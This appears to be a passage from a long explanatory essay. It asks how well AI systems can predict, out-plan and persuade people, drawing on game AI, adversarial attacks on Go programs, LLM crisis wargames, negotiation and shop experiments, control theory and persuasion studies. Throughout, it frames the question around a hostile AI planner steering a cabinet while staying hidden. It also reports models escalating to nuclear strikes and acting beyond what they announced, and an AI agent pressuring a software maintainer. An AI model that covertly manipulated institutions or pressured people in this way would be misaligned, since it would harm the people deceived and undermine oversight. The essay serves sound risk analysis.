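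*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested an earlier version of this method on 226 human games. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, that version predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games without negotiation, each with one program and six people who didn't know which player was the program. An average player would score about 14%. Four programs took part, and the ranking covers the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games:

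| Program | How it models the other players | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human-like, some more calculating than others | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but trained with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Exactly like the imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Like copies of itself | 13% | 32 |

BRBot's designers trained it only to find the best reply to the imitation model. That model sometimes makes blunders that real people avoid, so some of what BRBot learned was useless against people. The gap between BRBot and Diplodocus in the tournament is within the margin of error, but it was much wider when they played a mixed group of other programs (18% for BRBot, 28–29% for Diplodocus). DORA's poor tournament result is much harder to attribute to chance. The tournament also can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, and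 the human players received an hourly wage whether they won or lost.

Cicero also had to read and write messages. It inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations and wrote messages that served its plans. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it scored more than double the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This is strong play, but well short of what programs have achieved in chess.

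A planner in politics needs allies, so it is more like a Diplomacy player than a poker player. The minister's colleagues have to understand an offer before they can accept it, and the planner can't learn from equilibrium play how they will interpret it.

### Stratego and the newest results

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent can see where each piece is but not what it is. When two pieces meet, both players learn what they are, and the higher-ranking piece usually captures the other. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em, and the methods that worked for poker require too much computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Google DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 but didn't clearly surpass the best humans.

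Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, did so with a program called Ataraxos. After 163 million practice games against itself, it chooses each move like this:

1. A "belief network" generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, producing the likelier ones more often.
2. For each move it is considering, the program plays on from these imagined positions for up to 40 moves, choosing moves for both sides as it would itself.
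3. It estimates its chances in the positions it reaches and averages them for each candidate move.
4. It gives more probability to the moves with better averages, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Ataraxos does have to predict which piece is where, but its belief network learned entirely from games the program played against itself. The program therefore interprets a human's pieces as though the human had arranged and moved them the way Ataraxos would, and its estimates of who will win rest on the same assumption. It has no model of human players in general or of any particular player.

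In July 2025, it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match was designed to help the human find a weakness. It lasted three weeks, he earned more for better results, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending. (Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) gives 39 wins and describes the opponents as top-level players, but the paper says only that they were attendees.)

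Gabriele Farina, one of the program's designers, says people can panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, whereas Ataraxos doesn't overreact and so doesn't give away hidden information. The random choice in the last step also matters. When the team let the program settle into fixed habits too early in training, it often became easy to exploit.

According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, *Nature* published the work on 1 October 2026, and training cost under $8,000, compared with several million for DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues' program also beat three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. They report records in the cooperative card game Hanabi, but no games with human partners. Earlier self-play programs did badly with people in Hanabi.

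Another program has since beaten the best humans at Generals.io, a real-time online strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained it for a week on four graphics processors by plain self-play, without human data, and rewarded it only for winning (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

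The "superhuman" program still lost often, winning 74% of its games against one of these players and 64% against the other. Those win rates are enough to establish who is better over a long match, but in a conflict that happens only once, a player with a 74% chance of winning still has about a one in four chance of losing.

The games in which AI has yet to beat the best human players tend to involve communication. Clubic notes that an AI beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but only in a simplified version without bidding, the phase in which partners tell each other about their cards.

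### How people beat superhuman Go programs

The minimax guarantee holds only for a perfect equilibrium strategy, and real programs only approximate one. A strategy's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent would win against it beyond the minimax value. In matching pennies, someone who shows heads 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2. Nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, but researchers can train an attacker against a Go program and measure how often it wins.

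Wang and colleagues trained an attacker to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies, which gave it an extremely good model of its opponent. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. With KataGo set to play at a level much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97% of games. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

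The attacker beats KataGo without playing Go well. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, can see the danger and beat the attacker. The stronger player therefore doesn't always win, even in a game with fixed rules where both sides see the whole board.

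A skilled Go player who co-wrote the paper studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same strategy himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers got past all of them:

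- KataGo's developer had begun starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The updated program never lost to the original attacker. A retrained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a quite different trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.
- The researchers ran nine rounds of an arms race, training KataGo against each new attacker and then training the attacker again. The final version beat all the earlier attackers. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, though only 4% when it examined 4,096.
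- They built a strong Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was to blame. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack, and defending against any single fixed attack takes few resources. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that only meets opponents with its own style of play may never explore the positions where it is weak. They think a program might resist if it trained against many more attacks or kept learning during a contest, whereas the programs they attacked stayed fixed.

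None of this gives humans a method for beating a hostile AI. The attackers needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, and a hostile AI would try to withhold copies of itself. The trained program also did poorly when it used the same attack on other systems, winning 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against another, although people who understood the idea adapted it more successfully.

The Go results weaken the evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit. Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a flaw. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo, which had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their attacker did. They suggest that methods from poker and Stratego may be more robust than the one behind KataGo, but a three-week match is too short to tell.

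### What games supply

All these programs practised in an exact simulation of the game they would play. Ataraxos's simulator follows the rules of Stratego exactly, processes around ten million moves a second, and can return to any position so that the program can try a different move. The program could lose tens of millions of practice games at no cost except electricity. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

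There is no such simulator for a cabinet. Its members can delay a vote, call the police or do something nobody has listed as a possible move. A planner that tries a plan on them also can't reset them afterwards.

The goal of a game is also fixed. Ataraxos's opponent always wants to capture its flag, but the minister might give up her opposition to repeal in return for something else, or decide halfway through that she cares more about her reputation than about the law. Once both sides can gain from a deal, one side's gain is no longer always the other's loss, and the minimax guarantee no longer applies.

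A planner could instead practise on simulated ministers, perhaps played by a language model. But simulations drift away from what people do, and training against a flawed opponent rewards a program for exploiting the flaws. BRBot learned to profit from blunders that human players didn't make. The Go attacker almost always beat the program it had practised on but lost to amateurs. Even a plan that succeeds a million times against a simulated cabinet could fail against the real one for the same reason.

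## Planning against people in crisis simulations, negotiation and trade

In a political crisis or a price negotiation, unlike in chess or poker, the other side can bring in an ally, make an unexpected offer or change what the argument is about. Researchers have tested language models in settings a little more like this. In many of these experiments the opponents are also language models, so predicting them well doesn't show that a model can predict people.

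### Experts and models in the same crisis

A wargame is an exercise in which people play the decision-makers in an invented conflict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a stand-off near Taiwan between a US carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they had to respond after learning that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Over the two moves they could pick any of 21 actions, such as holding fire, special operations or calling up reserves.

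The researchers told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to imitate a team of human players as accurately as possible by writing out the team's discussion and then its choices. The study therefore tests prediction, though mostly of how groups behave on average. The experts never played against a model.

GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models did worse. The test was also lenient. By a rough calculation, with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could be statistically insignificant for an action that half the teams chose.

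The models were better at predicting what would make people act differently, which matters more to a planner. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate or to keep things as they were. Only China's attitude measurably affected the experts' choices. The same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5's choices also changed with the crew's training. This is a modest success at causal forecasting, but with only 48 teams, the study could have missed a real effect of the weapon's accuracy.

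The models had more trouble reproducing how a team's first move affected its second. Human teams that had taken calming actions in the first move took aggressive ones in the second 65% of the time, compared with 94% for teams that had started aggressively. GPT-4 came close, with 73% and 99%. GPT-4o's figures were 86% and 100%, so early restraint reduced later aggression less in its simulations than it did among human teams.

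The models failed most clearly at capturing differences between people. The researchers described every member of some simulated teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, but this made no significant difference to what the teams did. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. A planner using these models to rehearse a confrontation would have got much the same forecast for a dovish cabinet as for a hawkish one.

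These models are now outdated. Lamparth and colleagues expected stronger models to hold better discussions, but were less hopeful that further training would remove their unpredictable strategic preferences.

### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and asked them directly for forecasts. No humans played. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games, sometimes against a copy of themselves. Each turn went like this:

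1. Both models assess the situation and their opponent.
2. They predict the opponent's next action.
3. They announce an intention and privately choose an action, which need not match it.
4. Both actions take effect at once. After a nuclear-level choice, there is a small chance that an accident replaces the action with a more extreme one.

The models chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were described to them only in words. Payne gave each action a hidden value between −95 and 1,000 and used these values to score the forecasts. The table doesn't count wins in games between copies of the same model.

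| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The 50-point margin makes these forecasts look better than they are. All eleven non-nuclear forms of escalation, from a formal protest to total mobilisation, have values between 3 and 100. A model that predicted a border incursion (50) would count as within 50 points whether its rival recalled a diplomat or sent in its entire army. From a nuclear test (250) upwards, the values are so far apart that a prediction must name the exact action to fall within the margin, except for the top two, a final nuclear warning (950) and all-out nuclear war (1,000). It would also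 help to know how accurate the forecasts would be if they always predicted that the rival would repeat its last move.

The worst errors came in games with a deadline, where whoever held more territory at a set turn won unless somebody had already won outright. GPT-5.2 played timidly in the open-ended games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it became willing to use nuclear weapons, and its rivals didn't predict the change.

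In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left. Claude wrote in its assessment that desperation might override GPT-5.2's usual limits, but forecast a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 didn't follow through, and Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war.

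In both cases, the model had an accurate record of its rival's past behaviour and extrapolated from it after the incentives had changed. A human analyst might have made the same mistake. But a planner needs a forecast most in this situation, because an opponent about to lose everything has little reason to keep behaving as before.

The models could also miss an ongoing pattern. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, but at medium stakes they went further than announced 70% of the time. Payne reports that Claude's opponents didn't adapt, although they could see its recent announcements and actions side by side. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to Claude's poor judgement of itself and missed the possibility that it was deliberate.

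Payne can't separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without one. One of the deadline scenarios also told players that "all options must be considered". Only twelve games had a deadline. Still, Claude's results show that accurate forecasts don't guarantee victory, since it had the lowest average error in the tournament but lost four of its six deadline games.

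Payne's models would be odd practice opponents for someone preparing to face people. In about 650 choices, none of them picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Human leaders do sometimes concede, as the Soviet Union did when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier wargame, also without humans, in which all five models were prone to sudden escalation and followed no predictable pattern. It also lists interpreting an adversary's intentions among the tasks that need human insight. Payne's models did interpret each other, often quite well, but to test whether such a model can read people, experts would have to play against it and its forecasts of their moves would have to be scored.

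### Bargaining

Negotiation is easier to study than nuclear war because researchers can pay people real money for good deals, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a seller will accept $100 or more for a bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to $200. A sale at any price in between creates a total gain, or surplus, of $100. At $190 the seller gets $90 of that surplus, and at $110 only $10.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had people, LLMs and Bayesian agents (programs that update probabilities by a fixed mathematical rule) play the same bargaining game. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), which reviews research on AI negotiation, groups of humans and groups of LLMs achieved similar total surplus. The LLMs made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, and they accepted most offers themselves, while people conceded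 less and had more proposals rejected.

So an LLM could earn a similar surplus and still do worse than a person when the two negotiate with each other. An agent that accepts most offers does fine among others like it, but it would keep selling bicycles for $110 to someone who has noticed the habit.

The same review describes *Talking Terms*, a 2026 study that found LLM agents bargaining over supply contracts generally negotiated much as humans do. The two findings may not conflict, because an agent can go back and forth as people usually do and still settle too easily.

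*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which also covers supply contracts, applies a stricter standard by comparing the timing of the agents' deals, the type of contract and the division of the surplus with an equilibrium. Its experiments vary whether the buyer faces high or low demand, who makes the first proposal and how patient the two sides are. This comparison can show how closely an agent behaves like a perfectly rational firm, but predicting a human buyer is a different skill. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with thousands of simple games, equilibrium predicted people's choices poorly.

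In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a one-week market in which Claude agents traded real goods for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* explains that Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and for how much. The agents then did all the negotiating. Anthropic called the experiment *Project Deal* and wanted to learn, among other things, whether stronger models would have an advantage.

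Agents that ran on Opus, a larger version of Claude, sold items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less than agents that ran on a smaller version, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. The deals were worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, so the advantage was slightly more than a tenth of the average price.

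Humans owned the goods, but no human bargained with an agent. The stronger model may have done better because it predicted its rival better, or just because the weaker one gave in sooner. For a planner, it is more interesting that the people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice their disadvantage. Someone who doesn't know they are losing has no reason to change tactics, so the other side can go on exploiting them.

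### A shop and its customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), people bargained with an AI and usually came out ahead. A modified version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed seeing what they could talk it into. The shop lost money in the first phase.

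Some of the losses came from poor planning more than poor prediction, since the customers had all but told Claudius what they would do. In Anthropic's account of that phase, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without doing any research. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it held the same drink for free.

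With the discounts, however, Claudius understood its customers and made a sensible plan, but failed to stick to it when they asked for more. It had been handing out discount codes to people who pestered it for them, and giving some goods away. An employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and soon announced that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Poor memory may also have contributed to the reversal, since Anthropic mentions learning and memory among the main difficulties.

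In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and had better tools, including an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The rule improved the shop by making quotes higher and delivery dates more realistic, and it didn't require Claudius to understand customers any better.

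Anthropic also appointed an AI manager to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic says the manager and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. Discounts may also have fallen partly because customers had begun to tire of haggling.

The staff then tried other tricks. While they were choosing a name for the AI manager, one of them claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After more confusion, it announced that a human employee named Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the project's supervisors had to step in. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to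 go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Claudius does seem to have misjudged its customers in the vote, since anyone who knew the staff's habits would have suspected a joke. The customers also changed what the contest was about, which a chess player can't do. Claudius was getting better at setting prices, so they stopped arguing about prices and held an election.

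Anthropic suspects that many of the problems stem from training models to be helpful, which led Claudius to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, its main weakness was giving in to pressure, and the return of the discounts fits that explanation best. The episodes don't settle this, because they record what Claudius did but not what it expected its customers to do. Having Claudius predict customers' behavior before each negotiation, such as whether a customer would pay full price after a refusal, would show whether it misjudged people or gave in despite judging them correctly.

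Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the shop, and they found creative ways to get things for free, even in the second phase. Better models may still be harder to fool.

AI agents can also pressure people. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that one had tried to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

### Data and judgement in war

A forecast depends on the quality of the information behind it, and people must still decide what to aim for. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) base their argument about war in *Prediction and Judgment* on these two facts. Georgia Tech's summary of their work divides a decision into data about the situation, prediction, judgement about how best to serve one's goals and values, and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes data and judgement more valuable, much as cheaper printers increase the demand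 for ink.

An online shop usually has plenty of data about its customers and a clear aim, which is to sell them things, but in war both good data and clear aims may be missing. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that opponents will try to spoil each other's data and confuse each other's aims, since this can be easier than out-predicting an enemy. They expect wars that involve AI to be full of uncertainty and friction instead of quick and robotic, and conclude that human beings will matter more in them.

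The newer results support their point about data. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's record of restraint misled its rivals. In the shop, the staff supplied the false vote. Information about an opponent often comes from the opponent, who may have a reason to distort it, and a cleverer analysis of the same record won't always reveal the distortion.

Their point about judgement also has some support. Payne's models acted on different priorities in the same kinds of crisis. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's stated objectives put avoiding nuclear war ahead of winning back territory, while Claude accepted the risk of nuclear war. Claudius was supposed to make a profit but kept being generous. An army that handed decisions to systems like these would need people to decide what it was fighting for and to check that the systems were still pursuing that goal.

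Their conclusion about the importance of humans is less secure because it assumes that the machine makes the predictions and people supply the judgement. In Payne's simulation, the models also weighed the aims and chose the actions, and Claudius ran most of a business. The models often did these things badly, but their performance can improve. An AI system with a goal of its own wouldn't need a general to set its aims in a war, but it would still need reliable information about people who were trying to mislead it.

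## Correcting course and influencing people as substitutes for prediction

A plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works about 35% of the time if the planner can't change anything along the way. Now suppose the planner sees each failure as it happens and can repair half of them. For example, if one newspaper refuses a story, another may take it. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and the whole plan works 60% of the time, although the planner's forecasts are no better.

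Correcting course also reduces how far ahead a planner has to look. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, modelled a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to a changing world and pays for each adjustment. They found that short-run forecasts can be much more important than long-run ones, even when adjusting is expensive, because better forecasts of the distant future become available as it gets closer. Farmers are an exception, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the work, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), because they choose a crop at the start of the season and can't swap it when the weather turns out badly.

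The world in Millner and Heyen's model changes, but it doesn't try to defeat the decision-maker. A government might.

### How much information control needs

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, gives an exact minimum for how much a controller has to observe. Sahai and Mitter illustrate this in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* with a number $x$ that grows by half at every step, while an unknown disturbance adds or subtracts up to 0.5. Left alone, $x$ can grow without limit. The controller learns only whether $x$ is positive, which is one bit of information. It subtracts 1.5 if $x$ is positive and adds 1.5 otherwise.

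This is enough to keep $x$ between −2 and 2 forever. If $x$ is between 0 and 2, growth takes it to between 0 and 3, and the disturbance widens that range to between −0.5 and 3.5. Subtracting 1.5 brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same reasoning works for negative values. The controller never determines where in the range $x$ is and makes no long-range forecast.

In general, if errors grow by a factor $a$ at each step, holding the system steady against disturbances takes more than

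$$R = \log_2 a$$

bits per step. Each step stretches the range of possible positions by $a$, and $R$ bits of information can divide that range into $2^R$ parts and identify the right one. The controller keeps up only if it can divide the range at least as fast as the system stretches it. When errors grow by half, that takes about 0.6 bits, and when they grow fivefold, about 2.3. Engineers call this the data-rate theorem. It applies strictly to linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. For other systems, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), a similar formula applies near a resting point, but controlling the system from anywhere is a different problem.

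In Jeffrey Heninger's idealised pinball game, errors grow at least fivefold with every bounce. Predicting the ball's position after 12 bounces to within 2.4 cm requires measuring its starting position to within the width of an atom, which is about 28 bits more precise than the forecast. If errors grow exactly fivefold, steering the ball through 12 bounces also takes about 28 bits in total, but the controller gathers only 2.3 bits per bounce. No single measurement has to be much finer than 5 mm, and the controller can keep steering after the twelfth bounce by measuring again. However, the controller needs a way to nudge the ball between bounces.

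The information also has to be relevant. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem from the communication link to the sensors. If the observations carry too little information about the part of the system that is growing, no method of analysing them can make up for it, so the minimum is the same for a more intelligent controller as for a simple one. A planner might read thousands of a party's messages, far more than 2.3 bits, and still not learn whether the two members who will decide the vote have made up their minds.

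Corrections also have to arrive in time. Sahai and Mitter show that the usual measure of a noisy channel's capacity overstates how useful the channel is for control, because it allows long delays for correcting transmission mistakes, and the system keeps drifting during the delay. If an error grows fivefold at each step, it is 25 times larger by the time a correction arrives two steps late. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) calculated each correction one or more cycles ahead to control systems that move about as fast as the controller can respond, or faster. A slow controller therefore still needs a forecast, although a short one may be enough.

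### Control as a reply to chaos

Arguments from chaos show that some systems are unpredictable when nobody interferes with them, but such systems may still be controllable. When a professional pinball player catches the ball, the error that has built up disappears, so the 12-bounce limit on prediction doesn't cap the score.

The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said around 1950 that people would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* attributes the wording to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was recalling a talk about using computers in meteorology.

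Physicists have since controlled chaos in the laboratory. The best-known method, which Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published in 1990, relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically contains many repeating cycles that it never settles into. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains how it works:

1. The controller picks one of these cycles.
2. It waits until the system comes close to the cycle, as a chaotic system eventually does by itself.
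3. It measures the remaining gap and slightly changes one adjustable setting to push the system back towards the cycle.
4. It repeats the measurement and the correction for as long as it wants the cycle to continue.

A standard example is the logistic map,

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

which is chaotic when $r$ is 3.9. If $x$ is exactly 0.7436 (to four decimal places), it stays there. If it is too high by 0.001, it will be too low by 0.0019 at the next step, and within about ten steps it will be wandering over most of its range. But raising $r$ to 3.91 for a single step cancels almost the whole error. A change of a quarter of one percent, made at the right moment, replaces chaos with a constant.

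Experimenters have used the method on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed that the sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict can also help a controller move it quickly to a chosen state with small pushes. In a stable system, a small push has only a small effect.

The controller still has to observe the system. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit a controller observes lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could remove without observing. They applied this to the logistic map, with every available setting chaotic, and found that a controller that doesn't know the map's current state $x$ can't control it at all, because a nudge in the wrong direction makes the error worse.

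These successes don't transfer easily to politics. In the laboratory, the experimenter can turn a dial and see how the system responds. Nobody knows of a similar dial for a cabinet, or of a cycle that a cabinet would follow if someone kept nudging it. Even the weather, whose physics is well understood, has been hard to control. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) mentions Project Stormfury, in which aircraft seeded hurricanes with silver iodide to try to weaken them, and a Japanese programme exploring ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

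Proposed methods of weather control also depend on good forecasts. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes a method that runs many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and uses the difference between the best and worst results to design a push to the weather. A planner trying to steer events also has to know which way a push will move them, at least over the next few steps.

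### When a planner can correct course

A campaign to repeal a law is fairly well suited to this approach. If the minister resigns, the planner can see who replaces her and has months to adapt before parliament votes. An AI system could also follow the news and respond at any hour. But three things can prevent a planner from repairing the plan.

Some actions are irreversible. Once troops have surrounded a parliament, the plotters can't withdraw them and try something else. Suppose a plan has ten steps. The first nine each have a 95% chance of success after corrections, and the last, which can't be corrected, has a 50% chance. The whole plan then works about 32% of the time, and correcting the first nine steps perfectly would raise that only to 50%.

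Information can also come too late. If the minister decides privately on Monday and announces her decision on Friday, the planner may spend the week trying to influence a choice she has already made.

The most serious problem for a hostile planner is that people notice failures. Suppose the first failure in the ten-step plan alerts the other side, even if the planner repairs it, and each remaining step then has an 80% chance of success, including repairs. The chance of completing the plan falls from 60% to about 47%. A planner that has to stay hidden also can't make many exploratory moves, so it has fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Its opponents can correct course too. They might persuade the minister to withdraw her resignation, or replace her with someone who opposes repeal even more strongly.

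### Making people more predictable

Touchette and Lloyd's limit allows control of a system without observing it, if the action forces many different states into the same one. Someone who locks every door but one doesn't need to know which door people would have used. Laws, threats and bribes can work similarly, by making one choice so much better than the others that most people take it.

Influence can therefore replace prediction, but only if it is strong. When a minister has a 50% chance of resigning, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If pressure raises that chance to 90%, the best expected score improves to 0.09. Weak pressure can make her choice harder to predict. Raising the chance from 10% to 40% makes the resignation the planner wants more likely, but worsens the best expected score from 0.09 to 0.24.

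*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough experimental comparison of how well AI and skilled humans can influence people through conversation alone. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with either a person or an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

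All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives the average change in agreement, in points on the 100-point scale, compared with the non-political chat.

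| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row's lead comes from a slightly different calculation, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.) During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

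In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the comparison group. The increase was 7 pence for 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

### Persuading without reading the listener

The AI's main advantage over the debaters seems to have been that it wrote more and faster, so these results don't show that it understood its listeners better. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

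Slowing the AI down also cut the checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. A correlation across only 13 averages can't prove that making more claims caused the persuasion, but it fits the slowed-down test. A persuader who makes 37 claims doesn't have to predict which one will work on a particular listener.

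For this reason, the experiments are better evidence about influencing crowds than about controlling one person. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. But a planner who knew only that someone had started out opposed and had then talked to the AI could predict whether that person now supported the position barely better than by tossing a coin.

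The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

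If parliament votes eight months after a minister's resignation, members whom an AI persuaded in the first week may well have returned to their earlier views by then. The planner would have to persuade them again or wait to persuade them until just before the vote. Repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that to future research.

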